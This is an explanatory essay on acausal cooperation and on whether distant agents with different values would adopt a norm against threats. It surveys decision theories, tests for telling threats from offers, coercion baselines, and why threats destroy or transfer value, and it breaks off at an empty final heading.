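# Acausal cooperation and norms against threats among agents with different values

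## Agents with different values and cooperation without contact

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other. Each agent acts on the view that its own choice is evidence about the choices of agents who reason in a similar way, or is logically tied to those choices. Philosophers have discussed versions of the idea since at least the late 1970s, mostly with mutual help in mind. They have given less study to what such agents would do about extortion, which here means using a threat to obtain something from its target. A threat is roughly a commitment to harm someone unless they do as demanded. Such a threat is conceivable even without contact. The threatener would predict whether a distant target would give in and, if it predicted a refusal, would harm something the target values in the threatener's own part of the world.

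In a thread about acausal extortion on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much informal work on decision theory, one commenter suggested that there may be a general acausal norm against extortion. The commenter's reason was that extortion moves outcomes away from the Pareto frontier of everyone's values, meaning the outcomes from which no agent can gain unless another loses. The suggestion takes up one sentence and comes without a proof. It contains three claims:

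- Threats are inefficient: they lead to outcomes that the agents involved could all improve on.
- Inefficiency favours a norm: the waste gives agents with different values a common reason to adopt a no-threat norm, a shared policy of neither making threats nor rewarding them.
- The norm would be stable: agents who had adopted it would keep to it, including those who could profit from a threat.

A threat can destroy resources or transfer them, so a norm against threats may not benefit every agent. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 each. Alice can press a button that destroys $80 of Bob's money and costs her $10, and she demands $50 not to press it. If Bob refuses and she presses it, both lose money, leaving her with $90 and him with $20. If he pays, she has $150 and he has $50, and no money is destroyed. A norm that protects Bob would therefore deprive Alice of a chance to gain $50.

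### Efficiency, equilibrium and commitment

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Under uncertainty, the agent compares options by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. The table below shows the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are from Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), with dollars standing in for utility and Alice's payoff listed first.

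| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | $3, $3 | $0, $5 |
| **Alice defects** | $5, $0 | $1, $1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is off the Pareto frontier because both players would do better if they both cooperated. It is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Self-interested players can therefore end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone than an available alternative, so the inefficiency of threats does not by itself show that agents would give them up.

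One familiar way to secure cooperation is commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later choice she would otherwise not want to make. For example, Alice and Bob could sign an enforceable contract to cooperate. Commitment is equally useful for making threats. Once Bob has refused to pay, pressing the button would cost Alice $10 and gain her nothing, so her threat is credible only if she has bound herself to carry it out.

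### Playing against a near-copy

Suppose that Alice and Bob cannot sign an agreement, but Bob is a near-copy of Alice. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes near-copies who differ in a childhood memory or in skill at basketball, but not in anything that affects how they reason about the game. Theories of rational choice differ on what Alice should do.

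Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. Alice's choice does not cause Bob's, so the probability *q* that he cooperates is the same whatever she chooses. Her expected payoff is 3*q* dollars if she cooperates and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) dollars if she defects, which is 1 + *q* dollars more. She therefore defects, and Bob very likely does too.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. If Alice thinks that Bob will match her choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* dollars and defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At 80%, cooperating is worth $2.40 and defecting $1.80. Against an exact copy, cooperating is worth $3 and defecting $1.

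Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). FDT ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure. Since Bob runs almost the same procedure as Alice, she treats his choice as varying with hers, and she cooperates. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends the method to imperfect similarity. With an 80% correlation, Alice sets the probability of her own cooperation to 1 and of Bob's to 0.8. FDT is less exact than this suggests, because a full definition would need something like a formal theory of logical causality, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out.

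EDT and FDT agree about copies but can disagree in other cases. Oesterheld discusses an example from Yudkowsky in which a gene causes people both to chew gum and to develop fatal throat abscesses. The gum itself offers some protection. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. A naive evidential reasoner doesn't chew, because chewing would be evidence that she has the gene. An FDT agent chews, because the gene is not another instance of her decision procedure. Oesterheld notes that a careful evidential reasoner may also chew, because someone who decides by studying the statistics learns little about her genes from her decision.

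A decision theory can also be updateless, meaning that an agent who follows it keeps to the policy she would have chosen before learning her own situation. Oesterheld gives the example of a postal worker who reads the players' replies and reliably tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. An ordinary evidential reasoner then defects too, because her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs. The others hear the same kind of report and respond in the same way, so the forecast comes true. If they had all decided beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker told them, he would have reported that the others would cooperate. A target who learns that a threat against her is already in place faces a similar choice between reacting to the news and keeping to a policy.

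### From superrationality to large worlds

Hofstadter tested the argument for cooperation in his *Scientific American* column of June 1983. He asked twenty friends to each send him a C (cooperate) or a D (defect) without consulting anyone, to be played against each of the other nineteen at the payoffs in the table. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Hofstadter reasoned that if logic alone settles the question, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same answer, just as schoolchildren in distant counties all get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Everyone would then cooperate or everyone would defect, and cooperation pays more. He called people superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so. He also denied that this involves telepathy. A pupil who corrects her own answer changes her belief about what the other pupils wrote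 without changing what they wrote.

Fourteen of the twenty defected, earning $43 each against $15 for the six who cooperated. Of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports, one had flipped a coin, another did not want to appear in print as a defector, and Daniel Dennett expected to feel better about cooperating. The vote suggests that intelligent people will not converge on the argument unprompted, though it doesn't show whether the argument is sound. Fourny (2017) proved that superrational play in symmetric games is individually rational, meaning that no player receives less than she could have guaranteed herself.

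Oesterheld uses a simpler version in which each of twenty participants can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or $5 to her own. If all cooperate, they receive $38 each, and if all defect, they receive $5 each. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if it raises each other participant's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The required correlation falls as the number of players increases.

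Oesterheld concedes that people on Earth usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He proposes applying the argument to a much larger population. The universe probably extends far beyond what anyone here can observe or influence, and it probably contains many agents who think about such problems much as some humans do. He named this idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), including in the *Overview* of the literature from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR is a research group that did some of this work and does not currently prioritize it.

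### Why different values create gains

Agents who never meet can still trade in a sense if they care about events they will never observe. In an example adapted from Oesterheld, Alice wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. More effort on it would yield 1 unit by her standards, while the same effort spent on a society rich in art would yield 100 units by the standards of Bob, a distant art lover. Bob is in the reverse position, since his region is full of art and he could relieve a great deal of suffering with little loss to his own projects. Each gets 1 if both work only for their own values, and 100 if both work for each other's. Each is still tempted to defect, because Alice, for example, would get 101 by keeping to her own cause while Bob helped it. The two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma that no contract can solve.

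Cooperation produces a gain here because returns diminish locally and each agent cares about what happens in the other's region. With diminishing returns, the next unit of effort does more for a neglected value than for one already well served. An agent who cared only about her own surroundings would have nothing to gain. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) builds a formal bargaining model of the many-agent case, where Alice may benefit agents who can do nothing for her because she expects others who reason as she does to benefit her values.

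The argument requires agents who make decisions in similar ways but have different values. Gloor defends this combination in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, noting that an agent who will receive apples and an agent who will receive money can face the same decision if they care equally about their respective rewards. The concern for distant events that makes trade possible also exposes agents to threats. If Alice cares about suffering everywhere, a distant agent can threaten to cause it.

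### Norms that nobody can announce or police

Norms among people usually depend on someone stating them, noticing breaches and punishing offenders. Agents who cannot interact can do none of this. In *acausal normalcy*, Critch proposes that a norm could instead be reached by each party reasoning alone. An agent asks whether beings who reflect on what the norm should be would support some rule *x*, and supports *x* if so. Critch uses Payor's Lemma, a result in logic, to answer the worry that this seemingly circular reasoning leads to an infinite regress. If the box means "it is provable that", then from the condition ☐(☐*x* → *x*) → *x* one can derive *x* in six lines. In words, if agents will do *x* once they can prove that a proof of *x* would suffice for *x*, then they do *x*. The lemma does not single out any particular *x*, so Critch relies on Schelling points, options that stand out so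 clearly that people choose them without communicating. He suggests rules about respecting boundaries and asking for consent. He also stresses that such norms would not enforce themselves, and that humans break many of them.

A norm against threats amounts to a policy that each agent adopts separately, both as a possible threatener and as a possible target. Nobody enforces the policy, but agents have a reason to follow it when their choices are correlated. If an agent makes a threat, that is evidence that agents who reason like her are also making threats, some of them against things she values. An agent whose choices don't correlate with anyone else's lacks this reason to refrain from making threats.

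Whether distant agents would arrive at norms is also an open question. In a comment on Critch's post, Wei Dai asked why civilizations would not instead work out their ultimate values and merge them into one utility function. Critch replied that merging leaves an agent vulnerable, for instance to a partner that has deliberately exaggerated its preferences, so agents first need some rule about when and how to merge.

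### Doubts about acausal cooperation

Many decision theorists reject the argument at its first step. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends defection even between similar players because the prisoner's dilemma differs from the standard form of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take only a closed box or also take a second, smaller sum, and a reliable predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it foresaw that the player would leave the smaller one. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers would take both, as CDT recommends, and about 20% would take only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Critics of CDT point out that copies who defect will predictably get $1 when they could have had $3. Its defenders answer that a player whose copy is going to defect would get nothing by cooperating.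 A causal decision theorist can commit in advance to cooperate with copies that someone will make of her later, because the commitment then causes their choices, but this does not extend to strangers in distant regions who already exist.

People who accept the reasoning still have to establish how strong the correlations are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways they could arise. Separate agents may share parts of a decision procedure, or they may independently reach the same solution to a similar task. Neither explanation quantifies the correlation, and according to *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023), EDT cannot settle an ordinary prisoner's dilemma without explicit probabilities for the common causes of both choices. Gloor acknowledges that it may be extremely rare for two people to reason similarly enough. An experiment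 with language models suggests that the correlation can be fragile. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that the other player was 80% similar. It cooperated in one instance because it expected the other player to mirror its choice, and defected in another because defection was the dominant strategy.

Oesterheld argues that weak correlations can still matter because there are so many agents. If a billion of them each become 1% more likely to cooperate when Alice does, she can expect ten million more cooperators, even if 99.99% of all agents ignore the argument. This works if the correlation is uniformly weak, but it is less effective against an objection in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. DiGiovanni (2025) thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do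 not. When Alice cooperates, she also makes it more likely that agents with her values will help other agents instead of promoting those values, and a larger universe multiplies that loss along with the gain. In the example above, where the helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 100, and assuming equal numbers of both kinds of agent, Alice benefits from cooperating only if her correlation with agents who share her values is less than 100 times her correlation with the others. Nobody has measured that ratio, and the threshold falls quickly when the recipient's gain is smaller relative to the helper's loss.

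Differences between agents make cooperation harder even when their decisions are strongly correlated. Armstrong, in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), observes that the case for superrationality is strong for identical agents but breaks down when agents are not identical or not known to be identical. Agents in unequal positions can disagree about who should receive most of the gains, which turns what looked like a single decision into a negotiation.

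## What separates a threat from an offer

Agents who follow a no-threat norm refuse threats but still want to accept good trades, so they need a way to tell the two apart. The wording of a proposal isn't enough because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, threats and offers both make what the speaker will do depend on what the listener does. A robber and a drug company selling life-saving medicine could both present the choice "your money or your life." *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, warns that if agents can't distinguish threats from offers, refraining from harm, such as leaving someone's car intact, looks like a gift.

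Agents who define threats differently would clash even if they all sincerely followed the norm against them. If Alice makes a demand that she considers an offer but Bob considers a threat, the norm permits her to make it and requires him to refuse. Without contact, they cannot discuss the disagreement, and each would prefer a definition that permits their own demands and forbids other people's. The norm therefore needs a test that agents with different values would apply in the same way, without first having to agree on what is good.

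### A decision tree for extortion

One attempt at a definition, from online discussion of decision theory, takes the form of a decision tree. The threatener moves first. She can leave things alone, which produces the default (the outcome that would occur if neither threat nor offer were made), or she can make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists. If he resists, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down. In the example of Alice's button, the payoffs are:

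| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Default | $100 | $100 |
| Bob surrenders and pays $50 | $150 | $50 |
| Bob resists and Alice presses the button | $90 | $20 |
| Bob resists and Alice backs down | $100 | $100 |

The situation is extortion if the payoffs satisfy four conditions:

- The threatener likes surrender best of all the outcomes, since otherwise the threat has no point.
- The target likes surrender less than the default.
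- The threatener likes carrying out the threat less than backing down, and less than the default.
- The target likes the carried-out threat less than the default.

Alice's demand meets all four conditions. The last one separates extortion from ordinary haggling. A customer who says she will leave unless the price drops is making a kind of threat, but if she leaves, the seller is no worse off than if she had never come in.

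Three of the four conditions refer to the default, so anyone who can redefine the default can change whether something counts as a threat. Suppose Alice claims that the button normally goes off every evening, and that the default is therefore $90 for her and $20 for Bob. By that standard, Bob gains $30 when he pays, and Alice is selling him a service. In real disputes, the parties often disagree about the default in this way. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that Cuba would have no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles with its allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Sometimes no default looks natural. If one person holds all the food and another all the water, both die unless they trade, which neither would ever choose.

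*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* questions why the target of a threat should compare anything with the default, which can no longer occur once the threat has been made. It suggests that "blackmail", its word for extortion of any kind, may just be a label people give to a proposal when their intuition tells them not to cooperate. If so, the advice to refuse blackmail relies on intuition to identify which proposals to refuse, and agents with different minds may not share human intuitions.

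### What a reputation for refusing would achieve

A commenter on the tree proposed a test that doesn't require an agreed default. A target of extortion is better off if others know he doesn't respond to such proposals, while a trading partner is better off if others know he does. If Alice knows Bob never pays, she leaves the button alone and he keeps his $100. If she knows he pays, he ends up with $50. But suppose Alice offers to mend Bob's roof for $50, and the repair is worth $80 to him. A reputation for never paying would then cost him $30.

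The test also shows that Alice's story about the evening button is misleading. Pressing costs her money, so she would not do it every evening unless she hoped for payment. If each press earned her $10, she would press even with no hope of payment from Bob, and his $50 would buy a real change in her behavior. A similar idea, from a discussion below *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, is to ask what the other player would do if she did not think you could respond to incentives. Someone objected that an agent who can't respond to incentives is not well defined. It is less demanding to imagine only that you have a reputation for refusing this kind of proposal, although you still have to judge how the proposer would have behaved.

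The main advantage of this test for agents with different values is that it refers only to beliefs and payoffs, but its results can be surprising. One participant in the same discussion imagined a man who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to spare yours. Most people would call that extortion, but he would blow up the car even if you were known to refuse such demands, so the counterfactual test classifies his demand as an offer. Another participant noticed that this gives agents a reason to make themselves sadistic, because their threats would then count as offers. The same participant suggested that the target could refuse on the assumption that such an agent would not have altered itself unless it expected targets to give in.

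The test also covers many threats that people approve of. Suppose a police negotiator tells a hostage-taker that officers will shoot him if he kills the hostage. The hostage-taker would have been better off with a reputation for ignoring such warnings, so the test counts the warning as extortion. A norm based on this test alone would forbid deterrence as well as extortion.

Another commenter defined extortion as spending resources to improve one's bargaining position in a zero-sum way, which changes who gets what but produces nothing. An insurer warns of fires that would happen anyway, whereas a protection racket has to set some fires, or at least acquire a credible ability to set them. This definition fits the conjecture that threats are inefficient, but it doesn't cover threats that cost little to make. If Alice finds the button already installed and can bind herself for free, she spends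 nothing if Bob pays and the $10 only if he refuses.

### Baselines in the philosophy of coercion

Philosophers have discussed the same problem under the name of coercion, mostly in response to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. He held that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an action worse for the recipient than they would have been in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Kiener's *Coercion* explains that this baseline can be statistical (what usually happens) or moral (what ought to happen). Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one.

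A statistical baseline would be hard for agents with no shared history to apply, and it favors whoever starts doing harm early. An agent who wanted payment could inflict the harm for a while before proposing to stop, as Alice pretended to have done with her button.

A moral baseline avoids this problem, and Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book framed the later debate, defended one for most purposes. But it presupposes moral agreement, which agents with different values lack. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, raised a related objection in the dispute over whether capitalist employers coerce their workers. He argued that if coercion were a moral concept, the parties would have to settle who was in the right before they could use the word, and by then it would no longer matter whether it applied. He preferred a morally neutral baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates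 his view with an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute woman on an island. If the employer has been stopping her from building a boat, the offer is coercive, because the baseline is the situation she would be in had he not interfered.

When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so he faces a threat. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that, by Gorr's own account, it would then be coercive for Smith to ask a fee for changing his television habits if Jones strongly disapproves of them. This would be a serious defect among agents who care about distant events, because almost anything an agent does in her own region will displease somebody elsewhere, and any request for payment to stop would count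 as a threat.

Blackmail in the narrow sense, a demand for payment to keep a secret, is hard to classify using a moral baseline because revealing the secret is often permissible. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrolls in a clinical trial. Some philosophers answer that a permissible act becomes an illegitimate threat when the proposer improperly ties it to a demand. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) argues that the proposal is coercive and the resulting agreement is fraudulent. The counterfactual test relies on neither idea. If the blackmailer would have kept quiet had he expected no payment, he is making a threat. If he would have gone to the police anyway, he is offering to sell his silence, though buying it may be objectionable for other reasons.

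### Three disputed cases

The tests give the same answer about Alice's button but different answers in less clear-cut cases. The table compares them on a fire brigade that strikes for higher pay, a passer-by who wants $1,000 to pull a drowning child from a pond, and a dominant buyer who will walk away unless a supplier cuts its price.

| | Statistical baseline | Moral baseline | Counterfactual test | Cost test |
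|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire brigade** | Threat, if working at the old wage is normal | Depends on what brigade and city owe each other | Threat if the firefighters would otherwise keep working, offer if they would leave | Extortion |
| **Rescuer** | Offer | Threat, if rescue is a duty | Threat if she would otherwise rescue for free, offer if she would walk on | Not extortion |
| **Dominant buyer** | Threat to a long-standing supplier, offer to a new one | Offer, unless she owes the supplier her business | Depends on which refusal one considers | Extortion only if she gives up a good deal for leverage |

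The counterfactual test separates striking from resigning. A strike costs firefighters their wages, so those with no better job would keep working if they knew that the city never gave in. Those with better jobs elsewhere would leave anyway, and the city would benefit from being known to match outside wages. However, the brigade can apply the same test to the city. If holding out hurts the city too, it would give in sooner to firefighters who never accept the old wage. Each side can then correctly accuse the other of making a threat. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* compared the strike to hawk-dove, a game in which each player wants to stand firm while the other yields, and both suffer if neither does. Under the cost test, both sides are also making threats, because both sacrifice something to change how they divide the same budget.

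Whether the rescuer's demand is a threat or an offer depends on her character. It is a threat if she is kind, because she would have saved the child for nothing, but the same demand is an offer from an agent that cared only about making paperclips and would have walked past. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university handout on Wertheimer, describes a similar split over a rescuer who charges a drowning man $10,000. The deal leaves him better off than drowning but worse off than if she had done her duty and saved him for free. Even the moral verdict is uncertain, because philosophers disagree about whether refusing an easy rescue violates anyone's rights.

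Suppose a dominant buyer insists on paying $11 for a part that a supplier can make for $10, though she would pay $15 if she had to. Whether her proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what refusal means. If it means refusing all business with her, the supplier would lose his $1 profit, so he benefits from being willing to trade, and her proposal is an offer. But if it means refusing any price below $15, a reputation for refusing would earn him $4 more, which makes her proposal a threat. The second definition would turn nearly all haggling into extortion, since each party usually gains when the other expects it to hold out for a better price.

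In an example from an online discussion, a buyer turns down a supplier at $10.50 because she wants a reputation for toughness, although finding and checking another will bring her total cost to at least $11. The cost test distinguishes this from leaving for a cheaper supplier, because here she spends at least 50 cents on leverage and there she would spend nothing on it. Joan McGregor's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is based on power instead. Under it, the buyer coerces the supplier if he depends on her, she can determine whether he suffers a serious harm such as ruin, and she takes advantage of this.

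### What a norm could do about disputed cases

A norm could cover only proposals that count as threats under every plausible test. Alice's proposal would qualify because Bob has no reason to expect her to press the button, she loses money by pressing it, and she would leave it alone if he never paid. Agents could leave strikes and hard bargaining to negotiation. But such a narrow norm gives threateners a reason to disguise their threats as offers. For example, a threatener could tell her target that someone else plans to hurt him and that she will prevent it if he covers her expenses.

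Agents could also settle on defaults in advance. Agreeing on a default may matter more than finding the right one, because everyone can then plan around it. Agents without contact would have to arrive at the same default independently, and respect for boundaries is one candidate. A participant in the discussion of the tree suggested choosing defaults that match what the parties would have negotiated, so that they wouldn't need to negotiate. Others objected that the result of a negotiation is often unpredictable, as it was with the missiles in Cuba. Formal models of bargaining don't remove the problem, since a threat can look just like a conditional payment in them.

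A target can also choose a policy without knowing whether each proposal is a threat or an offer. Suppose Bob can't tell whether he is facing Alice, who would press the button only to extract money, or a neighbor who profits from pressing it and will do so unless Bob pays $50. If he always pays, he keeps $50. If he always refuses, he keeps $100 when he faces Alice, because she predicts his policy and doesn't press, and $20 when he faces the neighbor, who does. Let *p* be the probability that he is facing the neighbor. Refusing then leaves him with an average of 100 − 80*p* dollars, which is more than $50 as long as *p* is below 62.5%. Two agents could accept this reasoning and still behave differently because they estimated *p* differently.

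Intentions are a poor guide to *p*. Suppose a photographer happens to catch an adulterous couple on film and asks them for a fee to suppress the picture. If photographers who avoid places where adulterous couples meet can't make a living and change jobs, the ones who remain will be those who keep running into such couples, even if none of them planned it. One couple's refusal might not stop a photographer from publishing, but if couples generally refused, fewer photographers could live off these pictures and fewer couples would face the demand.

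## When a threat wastes value and when it only transfers it

The conjecture begins with the claim that threats lead to outcomes that all the agents involved could improve on. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion works, has a version of the button example with larger sums that makes this easy to check. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value money linearly, so each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. Pressing Alice's button destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it.

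| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

Every division of the full $20,000 is on the Pareto frontier, including the one after Bob pays, so a successful threat only transfers money. Pressing the button destroys $10,500 and leaves both of them worse off than either alternative.

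Suppose that Alice makes the threat, and that it ends in harm with probability *q* and in payment otherwise. The expected joint loss is 10,500*q* dollars. Alice can expect 11,000 − 1,500*q* dollars and Bob 9,000 − 9,000*q*. If *q* is 10%, Alice can expect $10,850 and Bob $8,100, which is $1,050 less in total than without the threat. Alice is still $850 better off than without the threat, so abolishing threats would leave her worse off. Both would do better if Bob always paid. The waste is a reason to avoid carrying out threats, but agents could do that either by never threatening or by always giving in.

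### How the payoffs affect the risk of harm

In a companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann compares what each side could gain and lose. Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if she presses the button, a ratio of 2. Bob loses $1,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses and she presses the button. The ratio of what he loses by paying to the additional $9,000 he loses if the threat is carried out is about 0.11. The harm to Bob, $10,000, is 20 times what it costs Alice to inflict. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if Alice's ratio is above 1, Bob's is below 1 and the harm exceeds its cost to Alice, and suspects that failing any one of these conditions is enough to make extortion infeasible.

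These are rules of thumb, but a simple calculation supports part of them. Alice gains on average from making the threat if *q* is below two thirds. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, *q* would have to be below one sixth. Considering only this encounter, Bob does better to pay if he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press the button after a refusal. That threshold is 0.1% for a demand of $10 and 90% for a demand of $9,000. The threat also depends on Bob having something to hand over. If he had a PhD instead of money, and the button would annul it and erase his memory of it, Alice could hurt him badly but would have nothing to demand.

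Comparing the harm with its cost is harder when agents have different values. Alice's ratio and Bob's ratio each use one person's gains and losses, so the units cancel. Dividing Bob's loss by Alice's requires a common unit, which here is money. Without one, multiplying Bob's utility function by ten would describe the same preferences but raise the result from 20 to 200. The joint loss of $10,500 also depends on a common unit. Pressing the button is off the frontier even without a common unit, because Alice and Bob each prefer the alternatives by their own standards.

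Bob can make the threat less attractive by preparing to retaliate. In Baumann's example, he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to use it after she presses hers, pressing hers costs her $2,500 in total and costs him $11,000 (the example lets him go into debt). Her possible gain falls from 2 times her possible loss to 0.4 times. But if she presses anyway, they now lose $13,500 between them, so Bob's button reduces the expected waste only if it makes her more than about 22% less likely to press hers.

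### What successful threats can cost

A threat can waste resources even if Bob pays at once. Suppose Alice has to buy the button for $200. After he pays, she has $10,800 and he has $9,000. Both would have more if Alice had never bought the button and Bob had given her $900, but without the button he would have had no reason to give her anything.

Economists make the same point about theft. In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, Posner (1974) notes that theft moves wealth from one person to another, but the chance to steal leads people to spend resources on stealing and on protection against it, when those resources could have produced something else. His main subject is monopoly. He assumes that firms compete for a monopoly until spending another dollar raises its expected value to them by only a dollar. If costs are constant, the firms together spend as much as the monopoly is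 worth. If would-be threateners competed in the same way to extort $1,000 from Bob, they could waste $1,000 worth of resources even if nobody pressed a button.

Whether spending on defense is waste is more debatable. People would save the money they spend on locks if nobody stole. An essay from the Independent Institute objects to counting locks as waste, since prudent precautions are cheaper than having the police guard every house around the clock. This is a good argument for buying locks, but only because there are thieves. Visible precautions may also divert a thief to a neighbor's house, so householders may buy more of them than they would if they decided together. Baumann suggests that a potential target could accumulate knowledge instead of money, because a threatener can't take it. This protects her, but she is worse off than she would be without the threat if money would have been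 more useful to her.

The demand itself can be wasteful. Posner notes that stolen goods may be worth less to the thief than to the victim. Suppose Alice demands a family photograph worth $1,000 to Bob and $200 to her. If he can pay her $600 instead, both prefer that, so handing over the photograph is off the Pareto frontier. If he has nothing else to offer, handing it over is a transfer along the frontier, even though he loses more than she gains. When people can pay one another freely, any fall in total value means that everyone could have done better. Otherwise, it may mean only that one side lost more than the other gained. Distant agents who cannot send each other anything are in this second situation unless they can trade favors acausally.

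Threats may also harm third parties. In Baumann's example of terrorists who demand $1 million for a captured journalist, payment strengthens the group and encourages other groups to take hostages. A threatener may also lose later chances to trade with the target and with anyone else who hears about the threat. Baumann considers a threat auction, in which several threateners outbid one another with ever larger threats against the same target. The target could not satisfy all of them, so some might carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that this would work, because a target who faces many demands has more reason to refuse them all. If ten people with buttons like Alice's each demanded $1,000, Bob would lose everything by paying them all, so refusing could not leave him worse off.

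### Why informed agents might still end in conflict

Since Alice and Bob both prefer a settlement to the button, it may seem that they should always find one. Political scientists have the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two parties dividing $100, either of whom can start a fight that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each party, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. For Alice and Bob, the range of such settlements is enormous. It runs from Alice giving Bob just under $500 to Bob giving Alice just under $10,000. (How threats move a settlement within this range is a separate question from whether they waste anything.)

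Fearon explains the failure to settle mainly by private information and commitment problems. Private information matters because each side has a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose Bob has moved part of his money out of the button's reach, leaving either $1,000 or $4,000 exposed, and Alice thinks the two amounts are equally likely. She has bound herself to press the button if he refuses her demand. A demand for just under $1,000 is sure to succeed. A demand for just under $4,000 succeeds half the time, and otherwise she has to press the button, which costs her $500. The larger demand gains her about $1,750 on average, so she makes it. Bob could tell her that only $1,000 is exposed, but he would say that even if $4,000 were, so she learns nothing from it.

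In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that such warnings had little effect because German leaders knew Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Some information also loses its value when revealed. In 1904, the Japanese government had a better idea than the Russians of how well its army would fight, but explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work.

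A signal is more convincing if a less determined party would not want to send it. Such signals can waste value. For example, Alice might prove her resolve by carrying out part of the threat, which destroys some of the money they are bargaining over. Agents without contact cannot signal, so they have to rely on predictions of each other's payoffs and commitments.

A commitment problem arises when a settlement would benefit both sides but one of them would later break it. After Bob pays, Alice still has the button and can demand another $1,000. If he expects her to do this until his money runs out, paying gains him nothing. Fearon explains preventive war similarly. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining state may attack while it still can. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives a condition for such an attack in a model where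 two states divide territory over many rounds. Let *d* be the share of the territory's value that fighting destroys, and Δ the expected increase in the rising state's probability of winning. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. For example, if fighting destroys a fifth of the value, the declining state attacks when the expected shift is more than 25 percentage points.

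Powell notes that states may fight if permanently deterring an attack would cost more than trying to eliminate the danger. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list costs of peace as a separate cause of conflict. If Bob has to spend $300 a year guarding against Alice's button, he may prefer to spend $2,000 once on destroying it.

Fearon also considers whether wars happen because the parties cannot divide what is at stake, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. He finds this explanation less compelling, because parties can usually add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Powell treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. Both sides would be better off with a lottery that had the same odds as a war but none of the destruction, though it is hard to get the loser to accept the result.

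Two agents can make incompatible commitments even if they know all the payoffs. Baumann imagines agents who can read each other's source code. Bob might commit never to pay, which gives Alice no reason to threaten him, or Alice might commit to press the button if he refuses, which gives Bob a reason to pay. Baumann finds both outcomes plausible and sees no obvious solution. Neither outcome loses any money, but if each agent makes the commitment that favors them, Alice presses the button and they end up with $9,500 and nothing. Powell considers this kind of coordination failure only a weak explanation of conflict, because predicting when it will happen requires a theory of how agents choose among equilibria. The lack of such a theory matters more for agents who cannot communicate, because they cannot notice the mismatch and correct it. Whether a commitment to refuse would deter Alice depends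 on what she can predict and when.

### Harm that someone values

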